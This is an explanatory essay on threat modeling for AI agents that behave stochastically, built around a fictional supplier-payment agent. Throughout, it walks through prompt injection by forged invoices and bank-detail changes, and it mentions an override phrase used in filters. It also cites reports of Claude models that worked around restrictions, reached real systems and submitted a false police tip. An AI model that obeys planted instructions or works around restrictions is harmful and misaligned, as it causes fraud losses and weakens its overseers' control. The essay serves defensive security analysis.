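# Threat modeling for AI agents that behave stochastically

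## What classical security models assume about the program that acts

A threat model describes what a computer system has to protect, who may attack it and how, and which of its parts the defenders can rely on. Security engineers write one before choosing defenses, since a defense that stops a thief with a stolen password may do nothing against a dishonest employee. The practice developed around ordinary programs, whose instructions a reviewer can read and which normally do the same thing when given the same input. An AI agent, meaning a language model that calls software tools in a loop to carry out a task for someone, has neither property. It may pay a bill on one run and question the same bill on the next, and nobody can tell which it will do by reading the model's billions of numerical weights. Engineers call this behavior stochastic, meaning that it follows probabilities, and often the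 most anyone can say in advance is how frequently something will happen.

A fictional company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the suppliers' emails, picks out the invoices, looks up each supplier's bank account in the company's records and sends the money, up to $10,000 at a time. It handles 200 invoices a day on 250 working days, or 50,000 tasks a year. Most of the emails are genuine, but anyone can send one, and a forger who fools the agent once may collect $10,000.

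### Principals, objects and the table between them

Much of the vocabulary for describing such a system dates from the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore the one it holds accountable. A subject is whatever makes the request, usually a running program that acts for some principal. The company's finance manager is a principal. If the company gives the agent its own login, the agent is also a principal, and the process that runs it is a subject. An outside supplier is a principal in a weak sense, with permission only to send mail.

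Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, put all of this into a table, the access control matrix. Each row stands for what he called a domain, a context that carries certain powers, and later writers usually put a principal or a subject there. Each column stands for an object that needs protection, and each cell lists the operations allowed. For the company, a small part of the matrix might look like this:

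| | Inbox | Supplier list, with bank details | Payment service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | read | read, write | pay any amount, set limits |
| Invoice agent | read | read, write | pay up to $10,000 |
| Supplier | send a message | none | none |

The agent's job requires nearly every right in its row. The exception is the right to write to the supplier list, which the agent has because the company's accounting software offers only one type of login, and that login allows both viewing and editing suppliers.

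A table of permissions has no effect unless some mechanism enforces it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel's central idea was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The report required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it on every access, and that it be small enough for analysts to examine and test completely. In the company, the payment service is the reference monitor for payments. If the agent asks to send $12,000, the service checks the limit in the agent's row and refuses because the amount exceeds it, whatever reasons the agent gives.

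A system's trusted computing base consists of all the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold. "Trusted" means only that the defenders depend on those parts, whether or not they deserve trust. The base depends on the guarantee. For the guarantee that no payment by the agent exceeds $10,000, it includes the payment service, the machine it runs on and the people who can change the settings, but not the agent.

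Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error.

### Whether the models need a predictable program

People often object that classical security models assume predictable programs and so fail for agents. This objection has some merit. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that the code of a conventional distributed system fixes which components may call which, while an agent decides what to do as it runs, based on text that mixes instructions with other content it has read.

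The objection gets the history of the reference monitor backwards, though. Anderson's panel worried about a "malicious user", someone with a legitimate account who could write and run any program. Its report required a conclusive demonstration that such a user could not seize control of the system or reach data without authorization. The companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), described the reference monitor as a device for containing running programs, whether or not the user had written them. Lampson also wanted protection against "malice or error", first by users and then, for the same reasons, by programs. His rules for changing the access matrix include a flag that controls who may pass a right on to others, so that a buggy subordinate program cannot give access away.

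A program that makes random choices is an easy case by this standard. If the payment service can limit the worst program a hostile programmer could write to $10,000, it can limit the agent to $10,000 on every run, however the email is worded, and no one has to predict what the agent will do.

Prediction becomes necessary when the program is part of the trusted base. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended this check whenever the operating system was working on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore counted as part of the security apparatus and had to meet the panel's other conditions. With 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large to analyze completely. The panel did see a use for existing machines in systems that let people query a database but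 not write programs. Security in those systems would depend on the query program. Everyone who built or maintained that program, or the operating system beneath it, would need a clearance, because one hidden "trap door" could disable the controls.

Suppose the company wants a guarantee that it never pays for goods it didn't order. The payment service has no information about orders, so it correctly approves any request from a principal with the right to pay, as long as the amount is under the limit. Only the agent's reading of an invoice can stop a forged one from being paid. The agent is therefore part of the trusted base for this guarantee, although nobody decided to put it there.

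Excess permissions also make security depend on predicting what a program will do. Suppose that a script used to pay the invoices with the same all-purpose login the agent now uses. The script had the right to change suppliers' bank details but contained no instruction to do so, and an auditor could confirm this by searching the code. This violated least privilege, but the violation was fairly low-risk as long as nobody altered the script. The agent has the same right, and any text that persuades the agent can lead it to use that right. A message saying that a supplier has changed banks is ordinary business mail. If the agent updates the bank details because of a forged one, every later payment to that supplier goes to the forger.

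The smallest set of privileges is also harder to work out for an agent than for a script, and the consequences of skipping that work are worse. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with phone apps. An app's developer picks permissions from a fixed list, and a reviewer can check them against the code. An agent's permissions have to be derived from a request in everyday language. A request to comment on one numbered item in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, requires access to that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the item, the agent no longer needs the right to write, but text from the page, which may be hostile, is already in its working context and could influence any attempt to derive the new permissions. Zhou and Zhang add that two routes to the same goal can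 need different rights. An agent allowed to read a record can process it locally or send it to an outside service, and permission to read does not include permission to disclose.

### The deputy and the forger

The supplier's row in the matrix has a single entry, the right to send a message. If a message can make the agent pay, the supplier in effect gains the agent's right to make payments. Security engineers call a program that can be used this way a confused deputy.

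The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had given its compiler the right to write files in the compiler's own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and the license Tymshare had given it, and had no way to indicate which it was using for which file. The remedy was a capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user with no right to the billing file would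 have had no token for it to give the compiler.

When the deputy is an agent, attackers usually confuse it through prompt injection, planting instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows them. An attacker might write on an invoice, in white type on a white background, that the finance manager has already approved the bill and that payment should go to a new account at once.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warned against treating prompt injection as a familiar bug. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form field, and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterized queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never executes data as a command. A language model has no such separation,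 because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the preceding text, whoever wrote it. David C therefore proposed treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering not using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

The post also relays a rule of thumb from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose information it is processing. Under this rule, the agent has only the rights in the supplier's row of the matrix while it handles the supplier's mail, and that row includes no right to pay anyone. The rule is a good one, and it does not allow the company's current design, because the same model reads the mail and sends the money.

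*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) makes this point more formally. It argues that if a system feeds trusted instructions and untrusted content to a model as one stream of text, and separates the two only by what the text contains, then some text exists that makes the model treat the attacker's words as a trusted instruction with a probability above zero. Markers that label a passage as coming from the system or the user don't help, because they are also text and an attacker can imitate them. The proof is only a sketch, and it assumes that an attacker can cross any boundary a model has learned. It also doesn't establish whether the probability is closer to one in three or one in a billion, a difference that matters a great deal to the company.

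Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time, for anyone who supplied the file's name. Hardy could identify the license to write in its home directory as exactly what had made a correct program wrong. An agent, by contrast, may ignore a planted instruction on most readings and obey it on a few. An engineer therefore learns little from seeing the agent reject the forged invoice once, and one investigating a loss may rerun the same email and see the agent handle it properly.

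### Where the variation comes from

The largest source of variation is usually deliberate random sampling. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, which in theory removes chance.

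In practice, commercial services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a technical post from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In one demonstration, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different sums.

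Thinking Machines found that, in language models, the order of addition changes mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several customers' requests together, the number of requests depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. The usual explanation, that a graphics chip runs thousands of calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable sequence, proved mostly mistaken for these models. The same matrix multiplication, run a thousand times on the same data, gave results identical to the last bit. The differences caused by batch size are usually tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and everything the model writes afterward builds on the other token. Whether the agent pays a doubtful invoice could therefore depend on how many other people are using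 the server at that moment. Thinking Machines' fix is to rewrite the low-level routines so that they add in the same order at every batch size, which makes them somewhat slower.

The agent's surroundings also vary. The model's input is everything in its working context, which for the invoice agent may include the date, earlier emails in the thread, the current supplier list and the results of earlier tool calls. Zhou and Zhang described workflows in which a contact's details change after someone has approved a message, or a service fails to confirm an operation and the agent cannot tell whether to repeat it. In such conditions, even a perfectly repeatable model will seldom receive the same input twice.

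### Why fixed decoding is not a cure

Suppose the company removes every source of chance it can. It sets the temperature to 0, uses the repeatable routines and freezes the agent's surroundings, so that each possible email leads to exactly one response. The agent is now deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but people may still be unable to predict its output for an input that nobody has tried. This is common in computing. A cryptographic hash function, for example, always turns the same document into the same short string of digits, but changing one letter of the document produces a string that no one could have guessed without running the function.

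A language model is less erratic than a hash, but it has the same gap, and the forger exploits it. Suppose the deterministic agent accepts one in 200 of the possible phrasings of a false notice of new bank details, and neither the company nor the forger knows which ones. A forger who picks a phrasing at random has a one in 200 chance of success, the same as against an agent that randomly accepts any phrasing one time in 200. Rewording the email draws a new sample, so the randomness comes from the choice of words rather than from the model. David C made a related remark about filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", noting that there are infinite ways to rephrase an attack.

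The figure of one in 200 understates the risk, because a forger need not choose a phrasing at random. Someone with access to the same model can try thousands of phrasings in private and send only one that works. Determinism helps this attacker. A phrasing that worked in rehearsal may fail against an agent that samples, but it will work against a deterministic agent whenever the rest of the input is the same, and perhaps at every other company with the same setup. Fixed decoding does let an engineer replay an incident exactly and check that a repair stops that particular email, but the replay does not show whether the repair would stop a different wording.

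### The claim that the trusted base has become probabilistic

Christodorescu and colleagues argued from facts like these that the trusted computing base of an agent system has become probabilistic because it now rests on a language model. They asked readers to imagine a memory defense built on a probabilistic NX bit. The NX bit is a hardware flag that stops a processor from running a region of memory as code, and it is useful because it works every time.

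Christodorescu and colleagues gave three reasons why a probabilistic base undermines the classical guarantees, and thought provable defenses on such a base "a challenging—perhaps impossible—task". First, a monitor that refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time still lets 1% through, and an attacker who can retry needs only one success. Second, no one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, though engineers can prove this for some conventional components. Third, because a model works with continuous quantities instead of a fixed set of instructions, attackers can use search and optimization to find harmless-looking inputs that cause a violation.

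Randomness accounts for less of this than the word "probabilistic" suggests. Only the 99% monitor depends on it, and even that monitor could be a deterministic model that errs on 1% of requests. The lack of proof and the search for hostile inputs would be equally serious problems for a deterministic model. Christodorescu and colleagues define the trusted computing base as something the attacker cannot influence. A model that reads the attacker's email fails that definition even if it is deterministic. It also fails two of Anderson's conditions, because a planted instruction can change the policy the model applies, and a network with billions of weights is too large to analyze completely.

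The model also doesn't have to be in the trusted computing base for every purpose. Bhattarai and Vu treated it as an untrusted component that only proposes actions, which a small deterministic monitor outside it allows or denies. However random the model's proposals are, the guarantee about forbidden actions holds if the monitor is correct and every action passes through it. This is Anderson's 1972 design with a language model in place of the malicious user's program. The claim by Christodorescu and colleagues is best read as a description of how people often build agents, since they also recommended using deterministic outside information to correct a model's mistakes. One system they cited compares a voice assistant's interpretation of a command with the user's browsing history and installed apps. The invoice agent's owner could use purchase orders as a similar check.

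Such a monitor cannot determine whether a permitted action is a good one. Bhattarai and Vu state that their guarantee covers authorization but not harm done through authorized actions. Suppose an approved supplier with a valid purchase order for consulting work sends a bill for $9,400, and a third of the hours on it were never worked. The account is on the list, the amount is under the limit, and the order exists, so the monitor allows the payment. If the company has left the agent to judge whether the hours are plausible, the agent is the trusted base for that judgment, and the company can describe the agent's reliability only as a rate.

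## Describing the agent and its attacker in terms of probability

Before the company can estimate how often its agent's judgment fails, it has to decide which actions count as failures, how much use to count them over, and who might be trying to cause them. These decisions make up most of the threat model for a stochastic agent.

### The agent as a distribution over actions

At any point in a task, the agent has a history h, which consists of its instructions, the email it is handling and the results of its tool calls so far. Given that history, the agent takes each possible next action a with some probability, written π(a | h). Suppose the agent has just read an invoice that names a different bank account from the one on file. It might ask the finance manager 97% of the time, pay the account on file 2.9% of the time and pay the new account 0.1% of the time.

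If the agent takes actions a₁ to aₙ after histories h₁ to hₙ, the probability of the whole run is the product of π(a₁ | h₁) through π(aₙ | hₙ), multiplied by the probability of each tool response. A real agent has far too many possible histories for anyone to write out π in full, but an engineer can sample from it by running the agent, or approximate it with something simpler, such as a Markov model learned from logs.

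The company then marks as violations the actions or sequences of actions that should not happen. A payment to an account that belongs to no supplier is a violation on its own. Paying an invoice twice is a violation only as a sequence, since each payment looks fine by itself. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety property as a logical formula that a whole sequence of actions either satisfies or breaks, such as a rule that a login must come before any access to data. An agent that refuses every invoice commits no violations but does no useful work, so the paper also defines a Safe Success Rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking the safety property.

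Violations are hard to write down precisely. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated plain-language requirements into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. People also leave gaps in the rules they write. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up sample tasks on random web pages and carried them out. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions." A count of violations based on that list could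 easily have missed the tip. When a company finds a case like this, it should add it to the list and search its old logs again, because the earlier counts may be too low.

### The unit of exposure

Suppose the company plans for one wrong payment per 10,000 tasks in ordinary use. If p is the probability of an error in one task, the expected number of errors in n tasks is n × p. If errors in different tasks are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table is based on five tool calls per task, at most one of them a wrong payment, and the last row is for 20 hypothetical companies that use the same agent.

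| Unit of exposure | Tasks | Expected wrong payments | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool call | 1/5 | 0.00002 | 0.002% |
| One task | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| One working day | 200 | 0.02 | 2% |
| One year | 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| One year, 20 companies | 1,000,000 | 100 | almost 100% |

Every row describes the same agent, but a salesperson would probably quote the first row and an auditor the fourth. The number of errors will vary from year to year, and under the same assumptions there is about a 3% chance of ten or more in any one year. Since no payment can exceed $10,000, the expected loss is at most $50,000 a year.

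Published measures use different units too. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines an Unsafe Action Rate as the share of test scenarios in which the agent breaks policy, and a Policy Adherence Rate as the share of individual actions that comply. For the invoice agent, these would be 0.01% and 99.998%. Subtracting the second from 100% gives a failure rate of 0.002% per action, and someone who mistook that for the rate per task would understate the risk by a factor of five.

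The choice matters even more when nobody knows how many of the runs could have gone wrong. In 2026 Anthropic investigated cases in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reported three incidents across six runs, out of 141,006 that Anthropic had reviewed. That is one incident per 47,000 runs, or one affected run in 23,500. Anthropic later found a fourth incident in runs that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Four incidents in 481 million is about one in 120 million. This rate is about 2,500 times lower than the first because the search covered more transcripts, not because the models had become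 safer. Many of the added transcripts came from non-cyber tests and other settings with little opportunity for a break-in, and an initial scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million. All four incidents happened in tests that one partner had built and mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anyone planning to run those tests again would want to know the rate per run in that faulty setup.

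The rate was very different when the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs (21%). A rate is therefore of little use without a description of the test conditions.

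### Errors and attacks need separate numbers

The invoice agent can send money to the wrong place because it misread a genuine email or because an attacker sent a forged one. The first kind of violation is spontaneous, and the company can estimate its rate from ordinary tasks. The second kind is steered, and its rate depends on how hard the attacker tries.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes mostly spontaneous violations by Claude models. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It attributed most of the behavior to what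 it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping," as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

This is good evidence that capable agents do such things without an attacker's help, but it doesn't give a threat modeler a rate to use. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an outside digest of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, does include rates. It lists circumvention of restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). An agent that needs five completions per invoice produces 250,000 a year, so even this low rate would allow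 up to 25 circumventions a year.

Persistence also suggests that spontaneous errors cluster in tasks where something blocks the agent. Suppose that 1% of the company's invoices name a supplier who isn't on the list, and that the agent mishandles one in 200 of these but only one in 20,000 of the rest. Each group then contributes about 2.5 wrong payments a year, and the average error rate is still one in 10,000. If a move to new accounting software temporarily leaves 20% of invoices without a matching supplier, the average rises to about one in 960, even though the agent's error rate within each group hasn't changed. Separate rates for routine and blocked tasks are therefore worth recording.

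An attacker can choose the inputs on which the agent does worst, so the failure rate under attack can be higher than the rate in ordinary use. To measure what an attack adds, *AgentSecBench* (2026) pairs each attacked task with a control, a clean copy that has the same instructions and permitted content but lacks the planted material. If the invoice agent makes a wrong payment on 6 of 1,000 doctored emails and on 1 of their 1,000 clean copies, the planted text accounts for roughly five of the six wrong payments.

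The two numbers also scale differently. If one forged email in 200 succeeds, ten forgeries a year add 0.05 expected wrong payments to the five spontaneous ones, while 2,000 forgeries add ten. The agent is the same in both cases, and the company doesn't control how many forgeries arrive.

### What the attacker has to work with

An attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker. *AgentSecBench*, for instance, allows one planted item per task and excludes attackers who adapt over several turns, so its results would probably understate the danger from a patient forger. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) objects that a plain success rate ignores how much effort an attack takes. It limits the number of strategies an attacker can try and the number of turns for each, then estimates the probability that the attacker reaches the goal within those limits. A forger with 20 cover stories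 who sends ten emails for each has 200 attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 200 chance of producing a payment, the forger has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

Feedback after a failed attempt changes the attacker's chance of success on the next one. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) followed 945 attacks of up to 15 rounds each, with feedback for the attacker between rounds. Three had succeeded by the end of the first round (0.32%), 35 by the third (3.7%), 85 by the tenth (9.0%) and 108 by the fifteenth (11.4%). If every round had been an independent try at the first round's rate, only 4.7% would have succeeded by the end. Using the average rate over the first three rounds would have predicted 17%. The chance per try isn't constant when attackers can learn or use the first round to set up later ones, so the company can't measure one attempt and extrapolate. But it can control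 some of the feedback, such as an automatic reply saying that the order number doesn't match, because a forger can learn from it what to fix.

The consequences and visibility of a failed try can matter as much as the success rate. A forger who has a constant 1 in 200 chance of success on each try, and can keep trying without being noticed, will almost certainly succeed eventually. If each failure carries a 10% chance that the finance manager notices and shuts the forger out permanently, the chance of ever succeeding falls to about 5%. This assumes the forger can't start again under another name, though that is easy to do by email.

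Finally, the threat model should state what the attacker can and cannot see or change. In *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), for example, the attacker controls a series of inputs to the agent, knows which tools it has and sees the normal interaction, but cannot alter the model, the tools, the credentials or the defenses. The invoice forger has less access, because the forger can't question the agent as one could a chatbot. Dehghantanha calls such a person a malicious content provider, who influences the agent only through material it reads. He separately lists attackers who have taken over a service the agent relies on. For the company, the first kind of attacker is a stranger, and the second is someone who has broken into a real supplier's mailbox.

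| | Stranger with an email account | Intruder in a supplier's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | hundreds, until filters react | a few, until the supplier notices |
| Feedback | whether money arrives, plus any reply | the same, plus all past correspondence |
| Cost of a failed try | close to nothing | possible loss of the mailbox |
| Control over inputs | one message and its attachments | messages in a thread the company already trusts |

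The company will rarely know an attacker's real budget. Dehghantanha recommends assuming that an agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it, which means planning for a success rate of 100%. That assumption is right for deciding what the agent should be able to do, but less helpful for comparing two versions of the agent, because it gives both the same success rate.

### Which events are independent

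The 99.3% chance of at least one wrong payment in a year assumes that tasks are independent, meaning that an error on one doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The expected number of errors, five a year, doesn't depend on this assumption. Suppose instead that all the agent's errors have a single cause. In one year out of 20, the model's provider releases an update that makes the agent misread a common invoice layout, and the agent makes 100 wrong payments before anyone notices. The average is still five a year, but the chance of any error in a given year is now 5%, and a bad year can cost $1 million. That loss might bankrupt a company that could absorb a $50,000 loss every year.

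A threat model should therefore list whatever could make failures happen together. Tasks may share a model, a prompt, a mistaken entry in the supplier list, or a trigger such as an unusual date format, and agents in a fleet may pass errors to one another. The four break-ins that Anthropic found had a common cause, since they all happened in misconfigured tests from the same partner. Ten more runs in that setup would have revealed little about how the models behave elsewhere.

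Running the same task repeatedly can help show where the variation lies. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agent security, uses a measure called pass^k, which estimates the probability that k independent runs of a task all succeed. If c of n runs succeeded, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. The benchmark then averages this over tasks. An agent with a 90% chance of getting each invoice right and an agent that always gets the same 90% of invoices right have the same overall accuracy, but with k = 5 the first scores 59% and the second 90%. The second agent will repeat its mistakes whenever the same invoices come in, though an engineer can find and fix those mistakes.

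Attacks raise the same issue. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that cumulative success grows differently for near-identical, independently varied and adaptive attempts, and recommends that researchers report how varied their attempts were. If the agent's response depends mainly on an email's wording, sending one forgery 200 times may work hardly better than sending it once, and the 63% above would apply only to a forger who keeps rewriting the email.

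### What a conventional threat list leaves out

Many security teams would start with STRIDE, a checklist from Microsoft whose letters stand for six kinds of threat. For the invoice agent, a forger could pose as a supplier (spoofing) or get the agent to change bank details (tampering). Someone could deny having approved a payment (repudiation), or the agent could email one supplier's prices to another (information disclosure). Thousands of fake invoices could overwhelm the agent (denial of service), and a person with permission only to send mail could end up making payments (elevation of privilege).

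The list is useful because nobody can estimate the rate of a violation they haven't thought of, but it has no entry for an agent that misreads a genuine invoice. *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025), a Cloud Security Alliance post, adds two categories, "Lack of Accountability" and "Misunderstanding", and assigns 7 of 25 threats from lists by OWASP, a software security organization, to them. Misunderstanding covers the misread invoice. However, Novack defines it to include errors caused by either missing context or "malicious intervention", so it combines the two causes that most need separate probability estimates.

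Dehghantanha's taxonomy is more specific to agents. It sorts attacks by goal, entry point, the conditions they need and how long their effects last. The forged invoice fits easily, with fraud as its goal. The taxonomy has no place for a rate, a number of attempts or a link between failures. Elsewhere in the survey, Dehghantanha proposes suitable measurements, including repeated trials and the expected monetary loss over a fixed period.

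The difference matters when the company has to choose between repairs. STRIDE lists "forged change of bank details" and "invoice paid twice" as one item each. If the first happens once in ten years and costs $10,000, and the second happens four times a year and costs $2,000 each time, the second costs eight times as much per year on average. Conventional software has fairly stable ways of failing, as Microsoft notes in its guidance on threat modeling for AI, so a company could reasonably take an item off the list after fixing the bug. With an agent, a repair may only lower the rate of failure, and the company needs to know by how much.

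### Whether undecidability rules out the numbers

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *SoK*, reject this whole approach. They argue that agents' behavior is undecidable and that this "renders risk pre-quantification impossible." A question is undecidable if no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The best-known example is whether a given program will ever finish running, which is called the halting problem.

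The proof supposes that a perfect verifier exists, one that can determine whether any agent will ever break its permissions. For any program and input, one can build an agent whose instructions are to ignore everything else, simulate the program on that input, and carry out a forbidden deletion if and only if the program finishes. Running the verifier on this agent would then determine whether the program finishes. No algorithm can do that for every program and input, so no perfect verifier exists.

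The proof holds for idealized agents with unlimited time and memory, but the conclusion about risk doesn't follow from it. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible agent on every possible input. The company has one agent, and can stop each task after, say, 50 tool calls. It also doesn't need to predict any particular run, just as an insurer can price fire cover without knowing which houses will burn. If the company replays a million representative tasks in a sandbox and finds 100 wrong payments, it can estimate the rate at one in 10,000, with a standard error of about one in 100,000 if the runs are independent.

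If the argument held, it would also rule out measuring how often ordinary programs fail, because undecidability applies to them too. Engineers have long made such measurements. The argument also doesn't show that fixed permissions are useless, although Shi and colleagues present it as a proof that they fail. A reference monitor can block the forbidden deletion whether or not the simulated program finishes.

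Shi and colleagues then propose a rule that requires numbers. The system scores its trust in the agent's information and intentions, divides that by a score for how destructive an action could be, and permits the action only if the result exceeds a threshold. They intend the system to apply the rule while the agent is running, so it doesn't strictly contradict their claim about measuring risk in advance. But someone has to choose the threshold beforehand, which seems hard to do well without some idea of how often actions that score above it go wrong.

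They are more convincing when they observe that an agent's use of a permission depends on what it reads. An estimate based on last year's invoices applies to similar invoices, but not to an email that a forger will write next month after studying how the agent responds.

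## Setting limits that hold whatever the agent does

The company can make some violations impossible, so it needs no estimate for them. For example, its payment service already refuses any payment above $10,000. This is a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary code outside the model enforces whatever the model outputs. Hard limits take work to build and can block legitimate business, so the company has to choose which violations to prevent this way.

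### Never and rarely

The choice depends mainly on whether the company can undo the damage and how large the loss could be. If the agent pays a long-standing supplier twice, the supplier will normally return the money or deduct it from the next bill. Money sent to a forger is usually gone. Information is even harder to get back, since, as Zhou and Zhang point out, revoking access cannot recall what a recipient already has. For the invoice agent, the sorting might look like this:

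| Violation | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account that belongs to no supplier | seldom | up to $10,000 each time | never |
| Unauthorized change to a supplier's bank details | until the next payment | every later payment to that supplier | never |
| One supplier's prices emailed to another | no | hard to estimate | never |
| Bill paid twice because the supplier re-sent it under a new number | usually | staff time | rarely |
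| Payment for hours that nobody worked | sometimes | up to $10,000 each time | rarely |

The company tolerates the padded bill in the last row at a low rate because no code can check whether a consultant worked the hours, although the loss alone would put it among the violations that must never happen. The company could instead set a hard limit on something code can detect, for example by sending every bill for hourly work to the finance manager. The agent could then never pay a padded bill by itself, but the manager would also have to handle all the accurate ones.

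### What a monitor can enforce in a single run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs and halting it just before it breaks a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls both work this way. Such a mechanism has information only about the steps taken so far in one run, not about what the program will do next or what it would have done in a different run.

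Schneider derived from this three conditions that a policy must meet for a monitor to enforce it. The policy must judge each run by itself. Once a run has broken the policy, nothing later in the run can make it acceptable again. Every breach must show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. Access control is one, because every forbidden run contains a first attempt at a forbidden operation, and the monitor can stop the program there. No monitor can enforce a policy that fails any of the conditions, but meeting all three doesn't guarantee that a monitor exists.

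Some rules depend on earlier steps, so the monitor has to track them. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor has two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks all messages. The company could use the same kind of monitor to stop the agent from editing the supplier list once it has opened an outside email.

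Suppose the policy is that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 may end in a wrong payment, and the agent is about to make one. Whether this payment breaks the policy depends on the other runs. If the agent makes no other mistake in 5,000 invoices, the policy holds and the monitor did not need to block the payment. The policy therefore fails Schneider's first condition. Such a policy is called a hyperproperty, a term introduced in Clarkson and Schneider's *Hyperproperties* (2009). An ordinary property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable, while a hyperproperty classifies a whole system by the set of all runs it can produce. The paper's examples include a limit on the mean response time over all runs, which a system can meet even if a few runs are very slow.

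A monitor that halts runs can increase the failure rate. If one of 1,000 runs ends in a wrong payment and an overcautious monitor blocks 900 of the good runs, the rate among the remaining runs is 1 in 100. This can't happen with a safety property, because it is a rule that every run has to satisfy, and removing runs never breaks such a rule.

A monitor that recognized every wrong payment could reduce the rate to zero by blocking them all. It would then enforce a stricter policy on single runs, which implies the policy on the rate. Schneider noted that monitors sold as preventing information leaks also enforce a stricter policy. Whether secret data influenced a message depends on what the program would have sent if the data had been different, so a monitor that observes one run can't enforce exactly the policy against leaks. It can enforce a stricter one, such as no messages after reading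 a file, but will then block some harmless messages too.

### One forged email and four designs

Suppose a forger emails the company posing as Harlow Paper, a real supplier. The forger includes a bill for $9,400, says that Harlow has changed banks, and asks the agent to update its records and pay the new account today. Suppose also that this time the agent treats the email as genuine.

The simplest design is a policy check on each tool call. In the version that Bhattarai and Vu describe, the model proposes an action from a fixed list of types, such as a payment with an account number and an amount. Ordinary code then allows or denies the proposal, and a separate component carries out allowed actions, so the model never contacts the payment service itself. If the policy permits payments only to accounts on the supplier list, the checker refuses to pay the forger. But the email also asked the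 agent to update the list, which the agent's login permits. Once the new account is on the list, the payment passes too, because each call is acceptable by itself.

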